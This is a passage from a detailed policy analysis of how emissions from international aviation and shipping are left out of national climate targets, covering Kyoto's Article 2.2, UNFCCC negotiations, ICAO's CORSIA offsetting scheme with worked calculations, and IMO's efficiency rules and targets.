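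Four of the seven submissions came from countries that wanted to wait. Australia thought that choosing a rule would prejudge the choice of policy. Japan did not want to prejudice the work of ICAO and IMO. New Zealand argued that national governments had few or no tools to influence these emissions, so allocating them would achieve little. The United States considered the matter settled for the first Kyoto period and thought that reopening it before ICAO and IMO had proposed measures would be "putting the cart before the horse".

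Switzerland wanted a decision on allocation by the end of the next year's climate conference. Norway wanted the emissions included in the targets for later periods and leaned towards allocating them by the vessel's route, shared between the countries at each end. The European Union, despite its 2005 deadline, would still consider leaving the emissions unallocated if the agencies made demonstrable progress. Panama, Liberia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates sent nothing. We can calculate which rules would have burdened them most, but we can't tell from that what they wanted or whether they would have blocked a decision.

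Europe did not agree on a rule. Denmark surveyed EU members in December 2002 and received preliminary, unofficial answers. The European Commission put fuel sale first for aviation and the vessel's route first for ships. Spain put airline nationality first, which assigned Spain the fewest emissions of the four rules it ranked, though the survey does not give its reasons. Austria's first choice was to leave countries out and set a cap for each airline and shipping company. Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom could not rank the options. The Commission also noted that it was not always clear whether the polluter was the passenger, the exporter, the airline or the company that sold the fuel. That is probably the deepest difficulty, because each possible polluter leads to a different rule.

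In a later Dutch report, *Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime*, Faber, Boon and colleagues (2006) argued that a state can take responsibility only for emissions its policies can influence, so they considered which policies would go with each rule. Assigning emissions by fuel sales would require coordinated fuel taxes, which governments were unlikely to agree on. Assigning them by nationality would let airlines from countries without targets take business from the rest. They favoured assigning emissions by the vessel's route, because a government can impose conditions on any ship or aircraft that uses its ports and airports, whatever its flag, and because the economies at both ends of a journey gain from the trade. This seems the best argument for a particular rule, though it does not answer the complaint from hub countries that much of their traffic is only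 passing through.

Faber and colleagues wrote that the talks were deadlocked by then, and they blamed both the rules and the way governments had divided the work. Negotiators discussed allocation under the climate convention and measures in ICAO and IMO, with little coordination between the two. Few governments would accept responsibility for emissions before they knew what policies would be available to limit them, and those policies were being discussed separately, often by other ministries.

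## How Kyoto passed the problem to ICAO and IMO and Paris left it there

The Kyoto Protocol left bunker fuel emissions out of its national limits and addressed them in one sentence. Under Article 2.2, Annex I Parties must "pursue limitation or reduction" of greenhouse gases from aviation and marine bunker fuels, "working through" ICAO for aircraft and IMO for ships. No later climate treaty has replaced or added to that sentence.

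### What Article 2.2 requires

Only Annex I Parties have this duty. Panama and Liberia, which have large ship registers, are not Annex I Parties, and neither are Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States is an Annex I Party but never ratified the protocol.

Article 2.2 imposes a light duty, with no number or date. To "pursue" a result is only to try for it, and a government can claim limitation if emissions grow more slowly than they would have otherwise. Article 3, which sets the national targets, is much stricter. Annex I Parties must "ensure" that their emissions "do not exceed" their assigned amounts, and they had to show "demonstrable progress" by 2005.

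Article 2.2 has no rule for what happens if ICAO and IMO fail to agree on limits, although the negotiators wrote a rule for failure to meet joint targets. An equivalent for bunker fuels might have moved the emissions into the totals of the countries that sold the fuel if the agencies had agreed nothing by, say, 2005. The main check is that Annex I Parties that ratified the protocol must explain in their periodic national reports how they are implementing the article, a duty the UNFCCC described in its 2005 review. A government could presumably do that by listing the proposals it had made at ICAO and IMO. When airlines later tried to rely on the article against the EU, the EU's Court of Justice found it too imprecise for that.

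Earlier in the negotiations, the EU and Switzerland wanted the protocol to mention taxation, while New Zealand proposed only that governments develop policies through the two agencies. A draft that the EU supported shortly before the conference included a tax on aviation fuel. In Kyoto the bunker provision disappeared from one draft and returned in a later one as part of a compromise. The negotiators had deleted the fuel tax. The provision was now a separate paragraph with the word "shall", whereas the other policies had become a list of examples for governments to choose from. The other half of the compromise, which Switzerland proposed, was the request to the convention's advisory body in decision 2/CP.3. The agencies were to cut the emissions and the advisory body was to work out how to count them, but neither had a deadline.

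ICAO is not a party to the climate convention, as the UNFCCC noted in its 1996 paper, and neither is IMO, so neither agency has a target it could miss. The EU said, in a position that the Danish Environmental Protection Agency reprints, that responsibility for unallocated emissions would lie with "the international community", which in practice is hard to distinguish from no one being responsible.

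Kyoto let the European Community join as a party alongside its member states. A compute treaty could likewise let the body that runs a pooled facility join and accept a limit, or it could name the states responsible for the facility. A treaty that only told its members to pursue restraint through the facility's board would repeat the approach of Kyoto's Article 2.2.

### Why governments chose the agencies

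It made sense to involve ICAO and IMO because both already regulated pollution. ICAO had limited three pollutants from new aircraft engines, including nitrogen oxides, since 1981. Its Council cut the nitrogen oxides limit by 20 per cent in 1993, but ICAO had no limit for carbon dioxide. A conference of the parties to MARPOL, IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, passed a resolution on carbon dioxide on 25 September 1997, eleven weeks before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol.

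A government that acts alone may also push the business elsewhere, and aviation law limits its options further. Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), a report by a Brussels campaign group, explains that the 1944 Chicago Convention, which founded ICAO, forbids countries to tax fuel already on board an aircraft when it lands. Governments later widened this into a general exemption for fuel on international flights and wrote it into many bilateral agreements. One country would find it very hard to undo these exemptions alone.

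IMO also has a procedural advantage, because its members can amend MARPOL by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting (PortNews, *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks*, 2026), while the climate conferences need consensus. In principle, then, a few opponents can block a decision on ships under the climate convention but not in IMO.

Airlines and shipping companies still argue for uniform rules. At the 2025 climate conference the airline association IATA, with the governments of Japan and Malaysia, asked governments to reaffirm ICAO as the global authority for international aviation emissions, according to AviationPros' *IATA, Governments, and Industry Groups Urge Stronger Global Coordination*. In November 2026 nine shipping associations warned that differing national and regional rules could make shipowners pay more than once for the same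 emissions. Companies have an interest in a single regulator, particularly one that has charged them little, but double charging is a real problem. Even Transport & Environment, which accused ICAO and IMO of failing on climate, reported that campaigners were still pressing them to act because they had the expertise.

All of this supports making the rules in ICAO and IMO, but it does not explain why governments gave them no emissions target or deadline. The climate treaty could have set a limit for each sector and left the agencies to decide how to meet it. A limit on a whole sector needs no allocation between countries and would not distort competition between airlines.

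### Equal treatment against differentiated responsibility

Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol combined two conflicting ideas of fairness. The climate treaties rest on "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries must do more because they have emitted more and can afford more. Shipping law rests on "no more favourable treatment", under which a rule applies to every ship whatever its flag, and ICAO has traditionally treated airlines equally too. Article 2.2 puts the duty on rich countries alone but requires them to work through agencies that write the same rules for everyone.

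Suppose IMO charged 100 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, but only to ships registered in Annex I countries. The container ship from the earlier examples, which emits 6,300 tonnes on its two voyages, would owe 630,000 dollars under the Greek flag and nothing under Panama's, so its owner would soon switch flags. If IMO charged every ship, the owner would gain nothing by switching, but a poor island that imports its food by sea would pay the same rate as Germany. Developing countries could fairly object that rich countries had promised to act first.

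A rule for rich countries' operators would also cover a shrinking share of traffic. The UNFCCC's 2005 review found that airlines with headquarters in Annex I countries carried 71 per cent of scheduled international passenger and freight traffic in 1990 and 64 per cent in 2002.

According to Transport & Environment, debate in both agencies was deadlocked over this choice by 2009. Developed countries wanted global measures to avoid distorting competition, while influential developing countries insisted that developed countries had the duty to act. In almost twelve years, neither agency had agreed on a binding measure to control these emissions.

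Yang (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Fairness in International Shipping Decarbonisation*, a working paper from the National University of Singapore, argues that the conflict is more conceptual than technical. The climate treaties understand fairness as a just distribution of burdens, while IMO understands it as the same procedure for all. The treaties also bind states, whereas IMO's rules apply to ships. Yang traces the maritime preference for uniformity to the customs of medieval merchants and the admiralty law that Britain imposed on its colonies, which may help explain why some countries do not regard it as neutral. The paper looks for ways to build differentiation into IMO's measures while keeping the same rules for every ship. One way is to charge all ships equally and spend more of the money in poorer countries.

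The clash of principles explains only part of the delay. One of the sharpest disputes at ICAO's 2007 assembly was a jurisdictional one between two rich parties, the United States and the EU, over whether a country could bring foreign airlines into its emissions trading scheme without their governments' consent. A government that did not want its airlines to pay could also use either principle as cover, and it is hard to tell from the outside when that happened.

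### The agenda item from 1995 to 2026

Deciding how to count the emissions remained the job of the climate convention's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), a committee of all the parties that prepares technical decisions for the annual conference. Before the first conference, the governments preparing it had already asked the secretariat to work with ICAO and IMO on options for allocating and controlling bunker emissions, according to a United Nations document from the time. In 1995 the conference invited the two agencies to contribute to the SBSTA's work, especially on allocation and control.

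The SBSTA made most of its decisions on these emissions in the next two years. At its first session it commissioned the options paper. In December 1996 it divided the subject into reliable inventories, allocation and control, and cut the eight options to five. It also noted that governments could work through ICAO and IMO on control, and a year later Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol required Annex I Parties to do so.

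After 1997 the committee concentrated on inventories. In 1999 it considered a special report on aviation that the IPCC had written at ICAO's request, and from then on it worked on methods of estimating and reporting emissions. In 2003 it stressed that reliable data mattered for any further work on decision 2/CP.3. The data improved, but the committee came no closer to allocating the emissions.

The UNFCCC's list of documents for the item includes none from ICAO or IMO between May 2005 and December 2009. Transport & Environment reported in June 2009 that the SBSTA had postponed the matter until 2010. Since December 2009, the agencies have sent reports to almost every session. For the June 2026 session, ICAO (2026) described the "aspirational goals" that its assemblies have adopted since 2010, and IMO (2026) reported on a "basket" of measures that its members were still developing.

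The discussions have become very short. The *COP30 Aviation Report*, by the aviation industry group ATAG, describes how the SBSTA's chair tried to close the item without discussion at the November 2025 session, but China objected and asked for a meeting. It lasted 50 minutes, with reports from the two agencies and a few comments, and only China asked questions about aviation. ATAG wrote approvingly that governments had dealt with the item smoothly, as always in recent years.

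In June 2026 delegates from Bhutan and Austria led informal consultations on the item. UNFCCC (2026), the report of that session, records only that the SBSTA continued to consider the matter and would do so again at its next session. The item reappeared on a later UNFCCC agenda as 12(b), under "Methodological issues".

Thirty years after the options paper, ICAO and IMO report regularly to the body that was supposed to decide who is responsible for the emissions. That body has no power to instruct the two agencies, and it has not used its power to recommend an allocation rule to the conference. The reports help anyone who wants to follow what the agencies are doing, but they don't make any government responsible for the result.

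### The Paris negotiations

Governments had two good chances to take responsibility for these emissions back from ICAO and IMO, in Copenhagen in 2009 and in Paris in 2015. According to Transport & Environment, many governments were frustrated with the agencies before Copenhagen and had started pressing for the new agreement to set reduction targets, the type of measures and a timetable for both sectors. The conference ended in a short political accord that mentions neither sector.

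The drafts in Paris contained a clause on bunker fuels in square brackets, which meant governments had not agreed on it. It would have had parties work through ICAO and IMO to limit or reduce these emissions, with a view to agreeing concrete measures. It resembled Kyoto's Article 2.2 but applied to all parties, not only those in Annex I. The draft of 9 December 2015 no longer contained the clause, and the Paris Agreement, adopted three days later, does not mention aviation, shipping, ICAO or IMO. Like Article 2.2, the clause set no target or deadline, so removing it probably made little difference to what could be legally enforced. But it would have been the first treaty provision to extend the duty to developing countries, and without it Article 2.2 remains the only sentence on the subject in the climate treaties.

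The Paris Agreement does not mention international aviation or shipping, and this started a dispute about what its targets cover. Under Article 4.4, developed countries should take the lead with "economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", and developing countries are encouraged to move towards economy-wide targets over time. Campaigners and some lawyers argue that airlines and ports are part of an economy, so an economy-wide target has to include their international traffic. They add that it would be odd to leave out two such large sectors when Article 4.1 calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of this century.

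On the opposing view, "economy-wide" means every sector counted in the national total, and the Paris reporting rules still keep international transport out of that total. Governments wrote those rules in 2018, three years after agreeing on the phrase, and could have changed the exclusion if they had thought the phrase required it.

The disagreement is over whether a reporting rule can determine the scope of a target, and it probably can't. The rule covers how compilers add up a table and does not stop a government from promising more, as the British and European caps on part of these emissions show. The campaigners' reading also fits the ordinary meaning of "economy-wide" better. But Article 4.4 uses "should", each government writes its own pledge, and no body has the power to correct it. A government that accepted the campaigners' argument would also have to choose which flights and voyages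 to count. If the Netherlands counted by fuel sale and Brazil by route, both would count part of the same ship's emissions, while other voyages would appear in nobody's target.

### Two advisory opinions

Two international courts have since said what states must do about greenhouse gases in general. Their opinions are advisory, so they carry weight but are not binding. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the first on 21 May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. It found that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and that the convention's parties must therefore take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. It also found that complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough by itself, and that states must act individually where appropriate as well as take part in global efforts.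 A government therefore probably could not meet its duty just by attending ICAO and IMO meetings.

The 1982 convention also indicates which state must regulate. Article 212 requires states to make laws against pollution through the air for ships that fly their flag and for ships and aircraft on their register. This resembles the option of allocating emissions by nationality, except that the state is responsible for regulating the operator, not for a quantity of emissions. The duty applies to Panama and Liberia, which have none under Kyoto's Article 2.2, but not to the United States, which has never joined the convention.

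The International Court of Justice followed on 23 July 2025, in answer to the UN General Assembly. It considered the Kyoto Protocol to be in force even though the last target period ended in 2020, so Article 2.2 still binds the Annex I Parties that belong to the protocol. It also found that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters under its jurisdiction. On the clash of principles, Yang quotes the court as calling differentiated responsibility "a core guiding principle" for carrying out the climate treaties. Developing countries can cite that in IMO, but the court was describing the climate treaties, which do not include MARPOL.

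The court also thought it scientifically possible to work out each state's contribution to global emissions. That is straightforward for a power station. For a Greek-owned ship that flies Panama's flag and burns Dutch fuel on the way to New York, the answer depends on the allocation rule, and neither court chose one. A state that sued another over its bunker emissions would first have to persuade the judges to adopt one of the rules that governments have had before them since 1996.

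## ICAO and the CORSIA offsetting scheme

ICAO took thirteen years after Kyoto to set a climate goal for airlines. In 2010 its Assembly, the meeting of all member governments, adopted two "aspirational" goals, to improve fuel efficiency by 2 per cent a year and to hold net carbon emissions at their 2020 level. Later Assemblies reaffirmed both (ICAO, 2023). In 2013 the Assembly decided to develop a single global market-based measure, and on 6 October 2016 it approved the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

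CORSIA depends on the 2010 goal being a limit on net emissions, which lets airlines emit more than a baseline if they pay for an equal reduction elsewhere. Airlines buy carbon credits and cancel them so that nobody can use them again. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that a project has avoided or removed. Airlines are responsible for offsetting, and the emissions stay outside every national total. ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*, adopted by the Assembly in 2025, contains the current rules. Its preamble states that the resolution does not prejudge negotiations under the climate convention, so the question of which country should answer for these emissions stays open.

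### Routes, phases and exemptions

CORSIA applies by route. A flight needs offsets if its departure and arrival countries both take part, regardless of the airline's nationality. If either country does not take part, airlines on that route only have to report their emissions. The scheme does not cover domestic flights.

Governments join CORSIA at different times, but all airlines on the same route face the same rule. This was a workable answer to the conflict between equal treatment and differentiated responsibility. India, for example, stayed out of the early phases to give its airlines time to grow, and joins in 2027, according to Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027* (2026). Neither Indian nor British airlines need offsets for flights between Delhi and London until 1 January 2027, when both will. The drawback is that a country that stays out also exempts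 foreign airlines on flights to and from it.

Participation in the pilot phase (2021 to 2023) and the first phase (2024 to 2026) was voluntary for governments, but binding on a country's airlines once its government had joined. The second phase, from 2027 to 2035, is mandatory for countries that had more than 0.5 per cent of international air traffic in 2018, and for the largest countries that together accounted for 90 per cent of it. ICAO measures traffic in revenue tonne-kilometres, each of which is one tonne of paying load carried one kilometre. Least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer. A volunteer can leave from 1 January of any year if it tells ICAO by 30 June of the year before.

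The number of participating countries rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026, and ICAO lists 134 for 2027. In 2024, 126 of ICAO's 193 members (65 per cent) took part, but the routes between them produced 361 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only about 60 per cent of the 597 million that governments reported for all international flights.

Before the 2025 Assembly, the trade publication GreenAir News reported that China wanted countries to have more say over their own baselines and types of credit, and did not regard 2027 as a binding deadline. In late 2026, CAPA's *China to participate in CORSIA for 2027 to 2029* reported that China would join after all, for the first three-year cycle of the second phase.

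Even on covered routes, CORSIA exempts airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year, aircraft with a maximum take-off mass below 5,700 kilograms, and humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. A new airline is also exempt for three years, or until its emissions pass 0.1 per cent of the 2019 total if that happens sooner. No other airline has to offset the exempt emissions.

### From fuel records to a bill in credits

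By 30 April each year, every airline submits an independently verified report on its emissions for the previous year. Governments check for implausible figures, fill gaps and send the data to ICAO by 31 July. ICAO publishes a growth factor by 31 October, and governments tell their airlines by 30 November how much they have to offset. Airlines meet these requirements every three years by cancelling credits. The deadline for 2024 to 2026 is 31 January 2028.

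CORSIA's data are much better than the early memo items. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter October 2025* (2025), 128 governments reported for 2024 and ICAO estimated the figures for ten others. The reports covered about 99 per cent of emissions. Governments also report emissions by pairs of countries, which is roughly what they would need to allocate aviation emissions by route. The climate secretariat's 1996 objection that this option needed too much data is now much weaker for aircraft.

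Two formulas turn these reports into a duty for each airline:

growth factor = (sector emissions − baseline) ÷ sector emissions

airline's duty = its covered emissions × growth factor

Sector emissions and the baseline include only routes that require offsets in a given year. For 2024, ICAO's *CORSIA Annual Sector's Growth Factor (SGF)* (2025) gives sector emissions of 361,159,641 tonnes and a baseline of 305,522,071 tonnes. The difference of 55.6 million tonnes, divided by sector emissions, gives a factor of 0.15405257. An airline with 10 million tonnes of covered emissions therefore has to offset 1,540,526 tonnes. ICAO first published a factor of about 15.95 per cent, then lowered it in December 2025 by excluding new airlines that were still exempt. This reduced the example airline's requirement by about 54,000 credits.

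ICAO's timetable scheduled the 2025 factor for the end of October 2026. A small rise in traffic has a large effect on the factor. If emissions on the same routes grew by 5 per cent and the baseline stayed the same, the factor would be (379.2 − 305.5) ÷ 379.2, or 19.4 per cent. The airline with 10 million tonnes would then have to offset 1.94 million tonnes, 26 per cent more than in 2024. These figures are illustrative, not ICAO's, and the baseline changes every year as countries join. Adding a country's routes lowers the factor if their emissions have grown less since 2019 than those of the routes already in the scheme.

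Until 2033, an airline's offsetting duty hardly depends on its own growth. Two airlines that each emit 10 million tonnes owe the same amount, even if one has doubled its emissions since 2019 and the other has not grown. From 2033 to 2035, 15 per cent of the duty will depend on the airline's own growth. If the sector's growth factor is 30 per cent by then, the airline that doubled from 5 to 10 million tonnes would owe 3.41 million tonnes, and the one that stayed at 10 million would owe 2.78 million.

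The formula also weakens the incentive to burn less fuel. An airline that avoids a tonne of carbon dioxide saves only about 0.15 of a credit. Credits cost around 12 to 13 dollars in November 2026, according to a Reuters report, *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026). The airline therefore saves about two dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, or six dollars per tonne of jet fuel, which costs hundreds of dollars. Airlines can also reduce their duty by using fuels that ICAO has certified as having a smaller carbon footprint, but a saving of six dollars a tonne gives them little reason to pay much more for those fuels.

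### How the baseline moved

The 2016 Assembly set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The pandemic then stopped most flights, which sharply lowered 2020 emissions and therefore the baseline. Airlines would have had to offset much of their recovery as if it were growth. The industry lobbied ICAO for a different rule, according to GreenAir News, and in 2020 ICAO's Council decided to use 2019 emissions alone for the pilot phase. Emissions stayed below that level throughout the pilot phase, so airlines had nothing to offset until 2024.

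The Council left the baseline for later years open. Environmental groups wanted to return to the original average, while the airline association IATA wanted to keep the 2019 baseline because of the cost. Governments put four options to the Council before the 2022 Assembly. According to Carbon Pulse's *Airline lobby IATA backs off plan to weaken CORSIA emissions baseline*, IATA dropped its request during the meeting, which allowed the Council's compromise to go ahead. The Assembly set the baseline at 85 per cent of 2019 emissions from 2024 onwards.

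The table applies each rule to an airline with 10 million tonnes of emissions on the routes that CORSIA covered in 2024. The last two rows come from ICAO's figures. The first row assumes that emissions in 2020 were 40 per cent of their 2019 level.

| Baseline | Baseline in million tonnes | Growth factor | Airline's duty in million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2019 and 2020 | 251.6 | 30.3% | 3.03 |
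| 2019 alone | 359.4 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 85 per cent of 2019 | 305.5 | 15.4% | 1.54 |

The choice of baseline affected how much airlines had to offset far more than anything they did themselves. Emissions on these routes were only 1.7 million tonnes higher in 2024 than in 2019, so about 97 per cent of the 2024 offsetting duty exists because the Assembly lowered the baseline by 15 per cent. The 2020 decision to drop the original average probably reduced offsetting as well. If emissions on covered routes grew by 12.6 per cent in 2024, as international aviation emissions did overall, they were about a tenth below the 2019 level in 2023. Airlines offset none of their 2023 emissions, but under the original average they would have had to offset roughly a fifth.

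In the airlines' defence, the governments that chose the average in 2016 expected 2020 to be a normal year with slightly more traffic than 2019, so they had in mind a baseline at or a little above the 2019 level. By that measure, the 85 per cent rule is stricter than the original deal. Campaigners could answer that the goal was to hold emissions at their 2020 level, and that emissions would have been easier to hold down while they were low. Either way, the governments that set the baseline could also move it, and the companies that had to pay were there to lobby them. If the owners of a pooled computing facility also set its separate allowance, they could raise it whenever it became inconvenient.

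### Credits and the countries that sell them

Airlines can use carbon credits only from programmes that ICAO's Council has approved on the advice of a technical body. Ten programmes were eligible for the first phase by June 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026). They include Gold Standard, the Verified Carbon Standard and a forest fund. Typical projects protect forests or replace the fuel in poor households' cooking stoves. Hannah Hauman of the trading house Trafigura told Reuters that only about 5 per cent of older credits qualified for schemes such as CORSIA.

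The project's host country also has to authorise the sale, because otherwise the country and the buyer could both claim the same reduction. Suppose a country has pledged under the Paris Agreement to emit no more than 100 million tonnes in a given year, and efficient stoves cut its emissions by 2 million tonnes, to 99 million. If it lets an airline buy those 2 million tonnes as credits and also counts them towards its own pledge, the same reduction offsets the airline's emissions and helps the country meet its target.

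The remedy is a corresponding adjustment to the host country's Paris accounts. The host issues a letter of authorisation for the credits and adds the tonnes it has sold back to its own emissions figure. In the example, the country has to report 101 million tonnes against its pledge of 100 million, so it must cut another million. When the buyer is another country, it subtracts the same amount from its own figure. An airline has no national account, so only the seller's figure changes.

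That makes the host country, which may have no connection with the flight, the only state whose climate accounts change because of it. Some developing countries are therefore wary of selling many credits quickly, in case they need the reductions for their own targets. Brazil, which could be a large supplier because of its rainforest, told Reuters that it was still finalising its rules and had not begun to authorise projects for CORSIA.

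The result is a shortage of credits. By August 2026 host countries had issued 42 letters of authorisation, covering about 72 million credits, according to CAPA's *IATA: CORSIA EEU supply growing* (2026). IATA estimated that airlines would need 200 to 250 million for 2024 to 2026, which left a gap of around 150 million. Its newer estimate, in CAPA's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026), lowers the need to between 169.5 and 214.8 million. But IATA counts only about 43 million credits that programmes have already labelled for CORSIA and airlines can use. Because 55.6 million tonnes of the need date from 2024, the new range implies an average of 57 to 80 million tonnes a year for 2025 and 2026.

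A price of 12 to 13 dollars looks low for a market this short of supply. Buyers may expect more countries to authorise credits before January 2028, or doubt that governments will punish airlines that fall short. ICAO leaves enforcement to its members, and several were still writing their rules in late 2026. Britain proposed a penalty of 100 pounds, or 134 dollars, for every tonne an airline fails to offset. For the airline in the example, the credits for 2024 would cost about 18 to 20 million dollars, and the British penalty for buying none would be about 206 million. If every country imposed a similar penalty, the price of credits would probably rise quickly. The consultancy Roland Berger put the cost of the first phase for all airlines at 3.6 to 9 billion dollars, assuming 20 to 50 dollars per credit.

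CAPA's *ICAO joins supporting alliance for CORSIA EEU supply* reported that ICAO has joined an alliance trying to increase the supply of CORSIA-eligible credits. The alliance includes IATA, whose members need the credits. Helping countries process authorisations faster is reasonable, but ICAO also decides which credits are eligible, and it now has a stake in there being plenty of them.

### Coverage and climate effect

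Supporters of CORSIA point to its reach. No other measure has led so many governments to accept a price, even a small one, on international aviation emissions. On the tenth anniversary of the 2016 decision, IATA said that more than 130 countries take part and that the scheme should cover about 85 per cent of emissions from 2027, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). IATA also expects the scheme to provide up to 120 billion dollars for climate projects by the time it ends. ICAO argues that a single worldwide scheme spares airlines from differing national charges, and has warned that the EU's 2026 proposal to charge for more international flights could undermine it.

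In 2022, after the Assembly lowered the baseline, Transport & Environment's *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme* calculated that airlines would offset only 22 per cent of international aviation emissions in 2030. Both this figure and IATA's 85 per cent can be right, because IATA's figure covers all emissions on routes in the scheme, while airlines offset only the part above the baseline. If emissions on those routes reach 115 per cent of their 2019 level, against a baseline of 85 per cent, the growth factor is (115 − 85) ÷ 115, or 26 per cent, and 26 per cent of IATA's 85 per cent is 22 per cent. For 2024 the equivalent share was about 9 per cent, or 55.6 million tonnes out of 597 million.

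IATA's claim that CORSIA will have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026 is harder to accept. Airlines will have to offset roughly that amount for the first phase, but they have until January 2028 to do it. There were only 43 million usable credits in October 2026, so most of the reductions had not yet reached the market.

A credit also has to represent a real reduction. The seller of credits from cooking stoves must estimate how much wood families would have burned without the new stoves, which nobody can observe. If the estimate is too high, the project earns credits for reductions that never happened, and those credits offset none of a flight's emissions. Transport & Environment, a campaign group that opposes CORSIA, dismissed the scheme's offsets as cheap and without environmental benefit, but its calculations concern coverage and ticket prices, not the quality of the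 credits.

There is some evidence on the other side. CORSIA's eligibility rules exclude most older credits, and ICAO's technical body raised concerns about a cooking-stove project in Zimbabwe, whose credits the scheme had not accepted by November 2026. These decisions show that ICAO turns credits away, but not that the ones it accepts are sound. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter December 2025* (2025) reports that the organization's 2025 review concentrated on the supply, demand and price of credits and certified fuels, and found the cost within earlier estimates. A review with that focus can't settle whether the accepted credits are sound either.

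The corresponding adjustment helps only if the host country's pledge is demanding. A country already on course to emit far less than its pledge allows can sell credits, adjust its accounts and still meet its target without further cuts. Governments set their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, so some pledges will be this loose, and a buyer can't easily tell which.

Even if every credit represented a real emissions cut, CORSIA would leave much of aviation's warming unaddressed. Airlines do not have to offset emissions below the baseline, which for 2024 was 305.5 million tonnes on the covered routes alone. Like the memo items, the scheme does not cover aviation's warming effects other than carbon dioxide. It will also hardly affect demand for flights. Transport & Environment estimated that it would add 1.70 euros to the cost of a ticket from Europe to the United States under the 2022 baseline.

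### The 2050 goal

In October 2022, the Assembly that lowered the baseline also adopted a long-term goal of net-zero carbon emissions from international aviation by 2050. According to CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, the resolution encourages ICAO and its members "to work together to strive to achieve" a "collective" and "aspirational" goal. In a 2023 report to the climate convention, ICAO said that the goal gives individual countries no specific obligations or commitments to reduce emissions, and that each country contributes according to its circumstances and within its own national timeframe.

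The 2050 goal does not legally bind any government or airline, and no country will have broken a promise about its own emissions if international aviation misses it. The Council monitors progress through regular reviews and governments' voluntary plans.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, still welcomed the goal, arguing that it could shape national policies and encourage investment in cleaner fuel. That is possible, since a fuel producer may be more willing to build a plant if 193 governments have said where the industry should be heading. But those governments can decide how much of that fuel to require, if any. China objected in 2025 that the 2050 goal and the earlier one for 2020 lacked enough technical and economic analysis and could unfairly burden developing countries.

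CORSIA gives airlines an obligation measured in tonnes, but it ends in 2035. The Council must hold a special review by the end of 2032 on whether to end, extend or change the scheme. The Assembly will have to decide what, if anything, applies to airlines between 2035 and 2050.

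## IMO's efficiency rules, targets and unadopted carbon price

IMO adopted its first binding climate rules in 2011, five years before ICAO agreed on CORSIA. The rules, in Annex VI of IMO's pollution treaty, MARPOL, limit the carbon dioxide a ship may emit for the work it does, but not total emissions. Since 2025 IMO's members have also been considering a draft fuel standard that includes a price on emissions, and in December 2026 they postponed its adoption for the second time.

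### Efficiency rules

Every new ship of the main cargo types must meet a limit on its Energy Efficiency Design Index, the grams of carbon dioxide it will emit to carry one tonne one nautical mile. Builders calculate the index from the ship's engine power, speed and capacity. The limit depends on the ship's type and size, and IMO lowers it in stages. Ships already at sea face a similar one-off test under rules that IMO adopted in 2021 and that entered into force on 1 November 2022, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *SC No. 9 of 2021* (2021). Many owners passed by limiting their engines' power.

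The 2021 rules also introduced a yearly rating, the Carbon Intensity Indicator, based on the fuel a ship actually burned. It divides the ship's carbon dioxide emissions for the year by its capacity and the distance it sailed, and grades the result from A to E. After one E, or three Ds in a row, the owner must write a plan for getting back to C. IMO's rules set no fine for a bad grade.

Suppose the container ship from the earlier examples can carry 50,000 tonnes and emits its 6,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 8,000 nautical miles. It then emits 15.75 grams per tonne of capacity per mile. If the ship is only four-fifths full, it emits 19.7 grams per tonne of cargo per mile. IMO publishes fleet averages of both measures, which it calls supply-based (capacity) and demand-based (cargo). The yearly rating uses capacity, so a half-empty ship can score as well as a full one. Cruise ships fit the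 formula badly, and at a session in spring 2026 governments could not agree whether to rate them by emissions per hour instead, according to *IMO MEPC 84* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian ship classification company DNV. IMO is reviewing the rating system until 2028.

None of these rules can control the total, because the total has two factors:

emissions = transport work × carbon intensity

If carbon intensity falls by a quarter while transport work (tonnes multiplied by distance) grows by half, emissions rise by 12.5 per cent (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025), carbon intensity fell by between 4.8 and 9.9 per cent from 2019 to 2023, depending on the method, but fuel consumption fell only from 213 to 211 million tonnes. Transport work must therefore have grown by roughly 4 to 10 per cent, offsetting nearly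 all of the improvement in intensity.

A per-run limit on training compute has the same weakness.

### The 2018 and 2023 strategies

IMO's targets for total emissions are in two strategies. The table sets out the main figures, with all reductions measured against 2008.

| | 2018 strategy | 2023 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions in 2030 | no target | at least 20% lower, striving for 30% |
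| Total emissions in 2040 | no target | at least 70% lower, striving for 80% |
| Total emissions in 2050 | at least 50% lower | net zero by or around 2050 |
| Carbon intensity in 2030 | at least 40% lower | at least 40% lower |
| Zero or near-zero emission fuels in 2030 | no target | at least 5% of energy, striving for 10% |

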